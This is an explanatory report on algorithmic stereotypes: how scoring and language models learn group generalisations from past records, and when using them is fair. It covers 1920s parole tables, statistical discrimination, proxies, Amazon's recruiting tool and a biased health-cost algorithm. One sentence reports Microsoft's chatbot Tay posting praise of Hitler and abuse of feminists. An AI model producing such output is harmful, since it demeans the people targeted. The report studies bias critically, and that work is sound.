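# Algorithmic stereotypes: how models generalise about groups from past records, and when that is fair

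## What an algorithmic stereotype is

An algorithmic stereotype is a pattern in a computer model's outputs that treats people as having a trait linked to their group in the training data. It can arise without a programmer writing it into the code. For example, a lender's model may give lower scores to applicants from certain districts because earlier borrowers there defaulted more often. A program that writes stories may make its nurses women and its surgeons men even when nobody specifies their gender.

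Banks, employers, police forces and courts use models to help decide whom to lend to, interview, watch or release. The models assess each person by what happened to similar people in the past. The subject is hard because doctors and insurers also judge people this way, and some generalisations about groups are true. Philosophers, statisticians, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about when a pattern in past records is an acceptable reason to treat a particular person worse.

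### Training on past cases

The lender's past records hold one row for each earlier borrower, with some facts (income, years in the current job, postcode) and an outcome, repaid or defaulted. The facts are the features and the outcome is the label. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, divides the process into a training phase and a test phase. In the training phase, a program searches the rows for relationships between features and labels. In the test phase, it receives a new applicant's features and uses those relationships to predict the unknown label. Johnson demonstrates this with a small model that classifies people as good or bad with computers based on their age, giving each person the most common label among the most similar past cases.

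A scoring model outputs a number or a class for a person. The output may be binary, such as high or low risk, or continuous, such as a number between 0 and 1. It may concern a present fact, such as whether the person holding a phone is its owner, or a future event, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains why this difference changes what counts as accurate. When a phone identifies the person holding it as its owner, the result is either right or wrong. But a model that gives a prisoner a 0.7 chance of reoffending may still be accurate if he never reoffends, provided that about seven in ten people with that score do.

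A language model learns from text instead of rows. It is trained mainly to predict the next piece of a passage, so the text supplies the labels, and the model can pick up what writers usually say about groups without anyone sorting people into them. Johnson cites a 2017 experiment by Caliskan and colleagues on an older kind of language software, which represents each word by the words that tend to appear near it. After training on 840 billion words from the internet, the software associated female names with family words more than with career words. Organisations now also use language models to rank job applications or advise on other decisions, so these models increasingly do the same work as models trained on rows.

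Race, sex and age are called protected attributes because law or morality often restricts decisions based on them. Deleting them from a model's features may achieve little, since another feature, such as postcode, can act as a proxy. A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected attribute, usually because the two are correlated. People disagree about which correlated features count as proxies.

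### The Chicago parole tables

The method predates computers. In 1923 Hornell Hart proposed scoring candidates for parole (supervised release before the end of a sentence) on items that seemed to go with success. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, did this a few years later. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, compares the procedure to the way life insurers tabulate past deaths by age and use the rates to predict future deaths.

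Burgess took the records of 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and compared 21 items, such as type of offence and work record, with whether each man had violated his parole. A man earned one point for every item on which his category had a lower violation rate than the average. Burgess then grouped the men by points and counted the violators in each group. For the prison at Joliet the result looked like this:

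| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Illinois began using such tables in 1933. When a prisoner came up for parole, the prison's sociologist and actuary sent the board the violation rate of his group. In modern terms, the items are features, violation is the label, and the table is the model.

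A board member who read "15.1 per cent" learned how 106 other men had behaved. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that risk scores in general show how often an outcome occurred among people with similar recorded traits and give no deep insight into the person. Burgess (1936) acknowledged in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* that even a man in the safest group might be one of the few violators, and he warned the board against using the figures too mechanically. Its members also had a psychiatrist's report, a parole officer's account of the job and home awaiting the man, and a hearing with the prisoner himself.

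They needed the other material because the table separated men less sharply than its top and bottom rows suggest. If a board had predicted that nobody at Joliet would violate parole, it would have been wrong about 285 men in 1,000. With the table, it would have changed its prediction only for the two lowest groups, where most men did violate, and it would still have been wrong about 243. The table would therefore have reduced errors by roughly 15 per cent, measured on the same men Burgess used to build it. Ohlin and Duncan, whose calculation Schuessler reports, found an average reduction of 16 per cent across twenty-two published tables.

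The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, which was a little over 28 per cent in the Joliet data. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged. A board that flagged everyone with six points or fewer would have flagged 34 of the 715 men who kept their parole, a false positive rate of just under 5 per cent. Calibration means that, in every group, people with a given score have the outcome at the rate the score states.

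A table's calibration can worsen over time. Illinois sociologists built a successor table in 1938, which Schuessler described as "equipped with memory but not foresight". A researcher named Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. Violation rates had fallen throughout the table, and its forecasts differed from outcomes by about 13 per cent on average.

Besides what a man had done, the items covered what sort of man he was. They included the prisoner's "social type", such as hobo, gangster, farm boy or recent immigrant, and his father's nationality (Harcourt, 2003, *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*). Another item was neighbourhood, which Burgess's private notes divide into categories that include "negro neighborhoods" (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*). Clark Tibbitts, who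 had assisted Burgess, built his own table, in which being Black counted directly against a prisoner.

Stevenson and Cox trace the tables to eugenic criminology, the doctrine that inborn defects in certain classes of people cause most crime. Their evidence about Burgess himself is partly circumstantial. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society and borrowed some of the doctrine's categories, but he wrote mostly about social causes of crime. They also decline to condemn present-day tools for their origins. Whatever Burgess believed about heredity, his tables applied an algorithmic stereotype, calculated by hand, because a man's score depended partly on how other men whose fathers came from the same country had behaved.

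### Neutral and pejorative definitions

The word "stereotype" comes from printing, where it meant a solid plate used to print the same page repeatedly. Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, made it popular as a term for habits of mind in his 1922 book *Public Opinion*. The opening chapter, *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads* (Lippmann, 1922), describes English, French and German residents of a remote island who learned from the mail steamer, six weeks late, that their countries were at war. People act on their picture of the world, and Lippmann thought that culture supplies much of it in advance. He wrote that for the most part "we define first and then see" (quoted in Brain Pickings, *The Antidote to Prejudice*, 2019).

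*Was Walter Lippmann Interested in Stereotyping?* (2009) argues that the concept of the stereotype predates Lippmann and that his book deals with mental templates in general. Social psychologists often credit him instead with inventing the concept, and assume that his main theme was prejudice against groups.

Here a stereotype is a generalisation about a social group that someone uses to judge its members. The word does not imply that the generalisation is false or that using it is wrong. The philosopher Erin Beeghly defends a similar view in her 2025 book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*. On her account, to stereotype an individual is to "judge that person by group membership" (quoted in Puddifoot 2026, *Book Review*). Johnson uses "bias" just as broadly. In her theory, bias exists wherever there is induction (inference from observed cases to new ones), so a bias can be reliable or unreliable,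 and harmless or vile.

In *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, Stegenga (2024) describes a bitter dispute among psychologists, some of whom hold that stereotypes are false by definition. Their opponents reply that many are fairly accurate, and that accuracy should be judged by evidence. Kinjal Dave, writing for Data & Society, argues that Lippmann's term "stereotype" carried a criticism that the field lost when it switched to "bias". She adds that calling an algorithm biased makes it sound like one flawed individual, when it works like an institution.

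Defining stereotypes pejoratively prejudges the hard questions. If stereotypes are false by definition, a model that has learned a true difference between groups cannot be stereotyping anyone, and the people it marks down cannot complain of being stereotyped. If stereotypes are wrongful by definition, nobody can call a pattern a stereotype until the moral question is settled. Beeghly rejects narrow definitions because they leave out some cases.

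Her broad definition, as Puddifoot points out, makes everybody a victim of stereotyping at some time, which makes it harder to say whose experience should carry most weight. Dave's point about institutions holds under any definition. The Joliet table was state policy, and it would have worked the same way under a board with no prejudiced members.

### "Hobos violate parole"

Stereotypes are usually stated without numbers. "Women are cautious" is what linguists call a generic. It attributes a feature to a group without giving a proportion, and it allows exceptions. A statistical claim, such as "60 per cent of these women chose the safer option", gives a figure. Whether a generic sounds true does not depend only on how common the feature is. Most books are paperbacks, yet "books are paperbacks" sounds false, while "mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true although very few of them do.

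Stegenga's explanation is that one form of words covers several different claims about probability. Write P(F|G) for the probability that something has feature F, given that it belongs to group G. "Gs are F" can then mean any of the following:

- All Gs are F: P(F|G) = 1.
- Most Gs are F: P(F|G) is above some threshold, which is at least 0.5.
- Gs are F more often than a contrast group G\*: P(F|G) / P(F|G\*) is above some threshold greater than 1.
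- Some Gs are F: P(F|G) > 0.
- Only Gs are F: P(G|F) = 1, which turns the probability round.

He adds that a generic needs something more than accident to hold the pattern in place, though social circumstances can do this as well as biology. Many philosophers and linguists reject probabilistic accounts of generics altogether. The list is still a good tool for taking a stereotype apart, as Burgess's figures for social types, which Harcourt reprints, show:

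| Violated parole | Pontiac | Menard | Joliet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 22.1% | 26.5% | 28.4% |
| Hobos | 14.3% | 46.8% | 70.5% |
| Recent immigrants | 36.8% | 16.7% | 4.0% |

The statement "hobos violate parole" was true of most hobos at Joliet. At Menard, just over half of hobos kept their parole, so the statement was true only in comparison with other prisoners. At Pontiac, hobos did better than average, so it was true only in the trivial sense that some of them violated parole. For recent immigrants, the order of the prisons was reversed. Some of these categories may have included few men, so chance could explain part of the differences between prisons.

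Stegenga describes two mistakes people make with such sentences. They hear a weak claim and remember a strong one, so that "more often than others" becomes "mostly". They also infer what the group is like by nature from how often something happened. It is also easy to reverse a probability, for example by misreading the Joliet figure to mean that 70.5 per cent of violators were hobos. When a scoring model outputs a probability, readers can see the number until someone replaces it with the words "high risk". A language model can produce the generic directly, with no number to check.

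### Unfair allocation and demeaning depiction

Algorithmic stereotypes can hurt people in two ways. One is allocative harm, which occurs when a model's output unfairly deprives someone of a good such as a job, a loan or their freedom. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality examined a program that St George's Hospital Medical School used for the first screening of applicants. The programmer had modelled it on the staff's choices, and Johnson reports that it unfairly rejected women and people with names that did not sound European.

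Representational harm comes from how a system depicts people, even when it denies nobody an opportunity or service. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, demeaned people in public. Microsoft shut it down in March 2016, after 16 hours, because it had posted praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists.

Some cases fall under both headings. Johnson cites a 2015 study by Datta and colleagues, in which Google's advertising software showed men more advertisements for coaching towards highly paid jobs than it showed women. An advertisement is only information, but a woman who never sees it may miss the job. The rest of this report focuses mostly on allocation, as does the literature the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys. Allocation involves a definite decision, a person who loses out and often an outcome to check the decision against. The report discusses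 depiction mainly where it affects decisions.

### Questions to answer before use

Anyone deciding whether to use such a model on people faces much the same questions as the Illinois board did. They have to know what the records measure. A parole violation is not the same as a crime, and it entered the file only if somebody noticed it. The files Burgess used also had no outcomes for men the board had kept in prison. People making this decision also have to find out what the model learned from the records, including any stereotype that affects the score through a proxy.

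The next question is whether a pattern among past cases is good enough evidence to expect the same of this person, in this place and year. Even good evidence may be unfair to use. A prisoner could fairly ask why his father's nationality should count against him at all, and a group could ask why its members bear more of the mistakes. If there are no good answers, the next step is to ask what can be changed in the data, in the model, or in how much a decision may depend on the prediction.

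## How a model learns a stereotype from past records

A program trained on past records has to treat some earlier cases as relevant to a new person and ignore others. This selection can introduce stereotypes, as is easy to see in the simplest learning method.

### A vote among the closest cases

Johnson uses the k-nearest neighbours method and starts with skis and snowboards. Her records list each object's length, width and label. On a plot of length against width, the long, narrow skis gather in one region and the snowboards in another. To classify a new object, the program plots it, finds the k closest past cases (the programmer chooses k) and assigns the majority label. In Johnson's example, k is 5 and the neighbours are four snowboards and one ski, so the program labels the object a snowboard.

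Johnson's model of who is good or bad with computers follows the same procedure, with age as the only feature. Suppose a woman is 70, and the closest past cases are people aged 67, 68, 71, 72 and 74. All but the 71-year-old were bad with computers, so the program labels her bad with computers by four votes to one. It has only subtracted ages and counted labels. The code contains no rule that old people are bad with computers, yet the program treats older people as if it did. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

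The result depends heavily on how the programmer defines resemblance. If the woman is a retired software engineer, matching her by age compares her with the wrong people. Adding a second feature, such as years of work in computing, would move her closer to other engineers and might reverse the vote. Setting k to 1 would also reverse it, because her closest neighbour is the skilled 71-year-old.

Johnson describes three ways such records could arise. The programmer might have collected them in a library on a day when teenagers were teaching social media to residents of an assisted living facility. The person assigning the labels might have marked older people down out of prejudice. Or the sample and the labels might both be sound, and older people in that society might really be worse with computers on average, possibly because of how society has treated them. The vote is the same in all three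 cases, so nobody can tell from the model's output how the records arose.

People may stereotype in this way too. In another of Johnson's examples, a man helps his elderly colleague Jan join a Zoom interview because he believes that elderly people are bad with computers. A second colleague also assumes that Jan needs help, but says that elderly people are as good with computers as anyone. Johnson suggests that the second colleague may be matching Jan to people she has met, without holding any general belief about elderly people. This is a conjecture about how a mind could work, not an experimental result. If it is right, asking people what they believe about a group is a poor way to find their stereotypes.

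### Correcting an unreliable rating

The program in Johnson's example has only one piece of information about the woman, her age. Employers and lenders usually have more information about an individual, but it is unreliable. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker makes up for unreliable evidence about a person with information about the person's group. Edmund Phelps published a short mathematical model of it in 1972, and *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) restated and criticised that model.

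Suppose an employer wants to predict the job ratings applicants would earn if hired. Each applicant belongs to one of two groups, A or B, and has a rating from an earlier job on the same scale. In the employer's records, group A averages 60 on both ratings and group B averages 50. Assume for now that the later job rating measures performance correctly, which would be false if managers were biased.

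The earlier rating is less trustworthy. It equals the person's real performance plus an error, which might come from luck or a lenient manager:

earlier rating = performance + error

The errors average zero and are unrelated to performance. The rating's reliability, r, is the share of the variation in earlier ratings within a group that reflects real differences in performance:

r = variance of performance / (variance of performance + variance of error)

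If the two variances are 60 and 40, r is 0.6.

Now consider an applicant from group A with an earlier rating of 70, which is 10 points above the group's average. People with high ratings include a good many who were lucky, so on average only six of those 10 points are real. The best estimate of the applicant's performance is 60 + 0.6 × 10, or 66. In general:

prediction = group average + r × (earlier rating − group average)

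Rearranging the terms gives the usual form:

prediction = r × earlier rating + (1 − r) × group average

For an applicant from group B with the same rating of 70, the prediction is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50, or 62. If the employer hires everyone with a prediction of at least 64, it hires the first applicant and rejects the second, although their files differ only in the group label. To be hired, a member of group A needs an earlier rating of about 66.7, and a member of group B needs about 73.3.

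The employer does not need the algebra to find this formula. As Aigner and Cain point out, it is the line that a least-squares regression (a standard way of fitting a line to data) would find from data on past recruits. Given their earlier ratings, group labels and later job ratings, a program would arrive at "0.6 × earlier rating + 20, plus 4 for members of group A". Those 4 points are the stereotype, and they equal (1 − r) times the difference between the group averages. They would fall to zero if the earlier rating were perfectly reliable. If it were completely unreliable, the program would give every applicant their group's average, and the gap would be the full 10 points.

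Predictions like these are right on average but often wrong about individuals. Given the variances above and bell-shaped distributions, the real performance of group B applicants rated 70 has a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Roughly a third of them would have performed above 64 if the employer had hired them. The employer hires all group A applicants with the same rating, and about a third of them will perform below 64.

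Aigner and Cain deny that this is discrimination in the economic sense. Members of group A with a rating of 70 perform better on average than members of group B with that rating, so paying them the same would underpay group A. They would look for the injustice earlier, in unequal schooling and training, and they accept that the law or good social policy may define discrimination differently. But by their own algebra, if two workers are equally good, the one from group B gets a prediction 4 points lower on average.

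A gap can appear even between groups that perform equally well. Suppose both groups average 60, but the earlier rating has a reliability of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. An applicant rated 80 then gets a prediction of 72 in group A and 68 in group B. For an applicant rated 40, the predictions are 48 and 52. Predictions for group B are closer to the average, which hurts the group's strongest applicants and helps its weakest. The two effects cancel out over all applicants, but group B loses out when an employer hires only from the top, because the applicants who gain are still predicted to perform too poorly to be hired.

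Aigner and Cain give an extreme case in which a test is perfectly reliable for white workers and useless for Black workers. If the employer requires above-average predicted performance, it hires half the white workers and none of the Black workers, although the two groups are equally able. Aigner and Cain thought lower reliability for Black applicants was generally the realistic assumption, and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for Black students.

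Computer scientists have used almost the same equation to describe stereotyping as a distortion. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, model it as a shift of each member of a group towards an "exemplar", a person whom others take to typify the group:

perceived value = (1 − α) × own value + α × exemplar's value

With α at 0.4 and an exemplar at group B's true average of 50, an applicant rated 70 comes out at 62, as in Phelps's model. But an exemplar need not be average. If the employer pictures group B as a particular man rated 40, the same applicant comes out at 58. Phelps's employer takes the average and the weight from evidence, but the model of Abbasi and colleagues doesn't require the exemplar or the weight to be based on evidence. The distortion happens when somebody records the data, before training, so a program that fits the data perfectly will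 reproduce it.

### Deleting the group label

Suppose the employer now removes the group label from its records but keeps each applicant's postcode, North or South. Half the applicants come from each postcode. In North, 80 per cent of applicants belong to group A, and in South, 80 per cent belong to group B. Within each group, people from North and South perform equally well.

The average in North is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50, or 58. In South it is 52. A program that has the postcode instead of the group will use these averages in the same formula. For applicants with an earlier rating of 70, the predictions become 42 + 0.4 × 58 = 65.2 in North and 42 + 0.4 × 52 = 62.8 in South. With the cutoff still at 64, the four kinds of applicant fare as follows:

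| Applicant rated 70 | With the group label | With postcode instead |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, North | 66, accepted | 65.2, accepted |
| Group A, South | 66, accepted | 62.8, rejected |
| Group B, North | 62, rejected | 65.2, accepted |
| Group B, South | 62, rejected | 62.8, rejected |

So the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. (This keeps r at 0.6 for simplicity. A refitted program would weight the earlier rating at about 0.66, because performance varies more within a mixed postcode than within one group, and the gap would be about 2.1 points.) Four in five members of group B live in South, and those with a rating of 70 still fail. Members of group A who live there and have the same rating now fail too, because of a stereotype about a group they do not belong to.

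More features make the substitute more accurate. If postcode, school and hobbies together identified an applicant's group correctly 95 per cent of the time, 3.6 of the 4 points would remain.

Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem, and traces it to training, which favours the available features that best predict the label. In her computer example, trust in Fox News could replace age, since the channel's median viewer was 65. She does not regard proxies as a rare defect, because even a program that recognises dogs in photographs uses pixels as a proxy for shape, and shape as a proxy for being a dog.

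Removing proxies can also remove useful information. Johnson imagines a philosophy department that hides applicants' names and relies on their publication records. Women wrote only 14 to 16 per cent of the papers in one study of philosophy journals, though they made up about 25 per cent of philosophy faculty, so relying on publication records will put them at a disadvantage. But publications also seem relevant to hiring, and the more such features the committee discards, the worse it will do at finding good candidates by the usual standards. Those standards come from the same unequal history, and Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

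### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon had this problem with a program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. According to Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a team in Edinburgh started work on the program in 2014. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs that the company had received over ten years. Most of those CVs came from men.

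By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not neutral between the sexes. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral towards the offending terms, but could not rule out that they would sort candidates by sex in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

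Dastin's account comes from five people who spoke anonymously. They said that the tool, besides being biased by sex, often recommended unqualified people and gave nearly random results. Amazon told him that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

A shortage of women in the records would be enough to explain the penalty if the models scored CVs by their resemblance to earlier ones, because the word "women's" would be rare in those. If the models instead predicted who got hired, the word would lower a score only if applicants who used it had been hired less often than similar applicants who did not. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, favours the first explanation, arguing that a tool which picks CVs similar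 to those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Dastin does not report which outcome the models learned to predict, so his account fits either explanation.

### What makes a feature a proxy

Amazon could easily delete the word "women's", but "executed" is a harder case. To remove proxies, an employer has to recognise them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several competing accounts of what makes something a proxy.

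On the simplest definition, a feature is a proxy for a protected attribute if the two go together strongly enough. Someone has to choose how strong the correlation must be and in which direction to measure it. The direction matters because nearly all graduates of a women's college are women, but very few women are graduates of that college. The definition is also broad. It could count income as a proxy for race in the United States, where the two are correlated, but a lender that could not consider income would struggle to lend at all.

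Prince and Schwarcz (2020) instead call a feature a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives an example from car insurance. Shopping at a men's clothing store may help to predict claims, but only because it reveals the customer's sex. This account is appealing because a ban on using sex would achieve little if insurers could use a feature whose only value was to reveal it.

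An employer with the right data can check for such a feature by testing whether it still predicts the outcome within each group. In the hiring example, members of group A average 60 in both postcodes and members of group B average 50 in both, so postcode adds nothing once the group is known and is only a disguised group label. Real postcodes usually still predict something within each group. An American ZIP code predicts loan repayment partly because it reflects wealth and income, so on this account it is not a proxy for race, even if a lender that uses it turns away a disproportionate number of Black applicants.

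Many people still feel that a ZIP code is a proxy, and a third account, from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, explains why. On her view, whether a feature is a proxy depends on how it came to pick out the people it does. ZIP codes in the United States correlate with race at least partly because of past housing discrimination, so she counts them as proxies. Likewise, postcode is a proxy if members of group B live in South because landlords in North refused to rent to them, but not if they moved there to be near a favourite park. The records would be identical in both cases, so no statistical test could show whether postcode is a proxy.

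American courts sometimes consider intention as well. In 1979, when almost all veterans were men, the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for civil service jobs. It declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because both men and women were non-veterans, and because it saw no evidence that the legislature had meant to exclude women. An intention test suits legislatures better than machine learning, because a program can find a proxy for sex that nobody meant it to find.

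*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that choosing between definitions is a political and moral decision that programmers now make by intuition. Courts have been inconsistent, treating location and ancestry as proxies for race but not certain hairstyles strongly associated with it. The article also argues that race probably can't be cleanly separated from its proxies, because officials have used features such as birthplace and ancestry to decide what race people belonged to. In the 1920s, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was not a "white person" and so could not become a citizen.

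Employers can reasonably start with the within-group test, though it requires the group labels that many of them delete. The test will catch a feature that only stands in for group membership, like the postcode in the hiring example. A feature that passes may still reflect the effects of past injustice, and whether to use it is then a moral question.

### Associations learned from text

A model can learn a stereotype from text just from which words appear near each other. The software that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested in 2017 represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, so words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists.

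Suppose that in a collection of text, "Amy" appears near "children" 8 times and near "office" twice. The same two counts are 2 and 8 for "John", 9 and 1 for "parents", and 1 and 9 for "salary". A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of counts, which for counts like these runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same proportions). "Amy" and "parents" score 0.99, while "John" and "parents" score 0.35. For "salary" the scores are reversed. The software has associated Amy with family and John with money, even if "Amy" and "parents" never appear in the same sentence. Real systems use vast numbers of surrounding words and compress the results into a few hundred numbers per word.

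The three researchers adapted psychologists' indirect tests of bias, which measure how readily people pair one set of words with another. They used the similarity between words instead of people's reactions. They compared each name's average similarity to one set of words, such as family terms, with its average similarity to a contrasting set, such as career terms. They then checked whether the results differed between female and male names.

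The software reproduced several well-known human patterns. Besides linking female names with family, it associated typically African-American names with unpleasant words more than with pleasant ones, and male names with science and mathematics more than with the arts. Narayanan argued that "natural language necessarily contains human biases" and that software trained on it will absorb them. Johnson finds this plausible and points to Google searches, in which people ask "Is my son gifted?" two and a half times as often as "Is my daughter gifted?" This evidence is indirect, because the software learned from web pages, not searches.

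The 2017 software gave each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the sentence. Current language models compute a new representation of each word from the passage around it, so "captain" can be represented differently in a CV and in a story about a ship. Researchers therefore need to run new tests to find out how much these models stereotype people. Any text about a person can still contain proxies. For example, if an employer removes the name from a CV before giving it to a language model, the CV may still include a women's chess club, a college and the applicant's choice of verbs.

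## Checking what the past records measure

The hiring example depends on the assumption that the later job rating measures how well people perform. A program cannot check this. If group B's ratings average ten points less than group A's, the program will learn a ten-point gap, whether the gap comes from the workers, their managers or the way somebody compiled the data.

At least four situations can produce such a gap. Johnson's example of computer skills included three: prejudiced labelling, a lopsided sample, and an accurate record of an unequal society. The fourth is a label that accurately records the wrong thing.

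| Situation | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The label records a prejudiced judgement | The label is somebody's opinion, and equally qualified people from different groups get different labels | Have others judge the same work without knowing the group |
| The label is a poor stand-in for what matters | People with the same score differ by group on a more direct measure | Find such a measure and compare the groups at each score |
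| A group is missing or thinly sampled | The group has few rows, and its estimates jump about from sample to sample | Compare the file with the people whom the model will judge, and test on a fresh sample |
| The record is accurate but the world is unequal | The gap survives the other three checks | Look for causes outside the file, such as unequal schooling |

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. More data will help if the sample is too small, but more prejudiced ratings would only help a program copy the prejudice more precisely.

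### A selection panel's grades

The screening program at St George's Hospital Medical School had a prejudiced label, the staff's own choices. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that Dr Franglen, a member of staff, developed the program to save work and make selection more consistent. He adjusted it by hand, as a learning program adjusts itself, until by 1979 its grades had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's.

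By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality found that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. About a quarter of applicants got an interview, so that is up to roughly one person wrongly refused for every eight interviewed.

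The correlation of 90 per cent or more measured how closely the program agreed with the panel, including the panel's prejudice, so it did not count in the program's favour as such a figure normally would. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias. One warning sign was that the label recorded only the school's own decision, not anything the applicants went on to do. Another was that women and minority applicants had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. Poor English could not explain this, since everyone who applied on that form would have had a good command of the language.

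St George's could have checked by asking colleagues to regrade a sample of forms with the name, sex and birthplace covered. Counting its students would have been misleading. About 12 per cent had names that did not sound European, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better than most of its London rivals. But nobody knew the racial mix of the applicants, so the success rate of each group could not be worked out. The Commission recommended adding a question about race to the form.

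### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

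The features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software's scores were close to calibrated for cost, the label it predicted, in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the scores were badly calibrated for health. When Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic illnesses, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had 4.8 on average, while white patients had 3.8.

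Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to get to a clinic or arrange childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' attitudes. If a group receives less care for the same illness, an accurate prediction of cost will understate how ill its members are.

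To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors' discretion made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent expected from a random choice among patients with the same scores.

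The team then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
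| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are defensible, but one puts nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as another. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

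The cost records were accurate, and an insurer could have safely used them to plan next year's budget, but they were a poor guide to who was ill. So developers can't judge whether a label is sound until they have decided what it is for. Liu and colleagues recommend deciding the purpose with the people concerned before looking at any data, because developers with plenty of data are tempted to predict whatever outcome is available.

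### Arrests in place of offences

Courts have a similar problem, but they have no medical tests to compare their records against. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether the police arrested past defendants again. Before an arrest, somebody has to notice the crime, and the police have to identify a suspect and decide to arrest them. The police also sometimes arrest the wrong person. Drug and traffic arrests depend heavily on where officers look, and members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for such offences. Two people who are equally likely to reoffend can therefore have different chances of re-arrest.

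Some researchers prefer to use only arrests for violent crime, and *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out their reasons. The attackers victims describe have roughly the same racial mix as the people arrested. Earlier studies found that the police arrest Black violent offenders no more often than white ones. Officers also have less discretion over serious crimes.

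Fogliato and colleagues examined almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of the incidents with a white offender and 42 per cent of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery (36 against 19 per cent) and small for murder and rape. So for assault and robbery, arrest records would understate offending by Black people more than by white people, which is the opposite of the usual worry about drug arrests.

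Much of the gap comes from where people live. For simple assault, the least serious crime in the study, the arrest rate was 26 per cent in Memphis and 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5 per cent of those with white offenders.

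Suppose a man in Memphis and a man in Nashville each have a 20 per cent chance of committing a simple assault that the police hear about. At the two cities' arrest rates, the man in Memphis has about a 5 per cent chance of being arrested for it, and the man in Nashville about 11 per cent. A model that learned from arrests would rate the man in Nashville about twice as dangerous.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, and that residents who distrust the police may help them less. Their data cannot confirm either explanation and omit crimes that nobody reported. Using only arrests for violent crimes reduces the effect of police discretion, but a model trained on these arrests will still partly learn how often the local police solve crimes.

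### Thin samples and real inequalities

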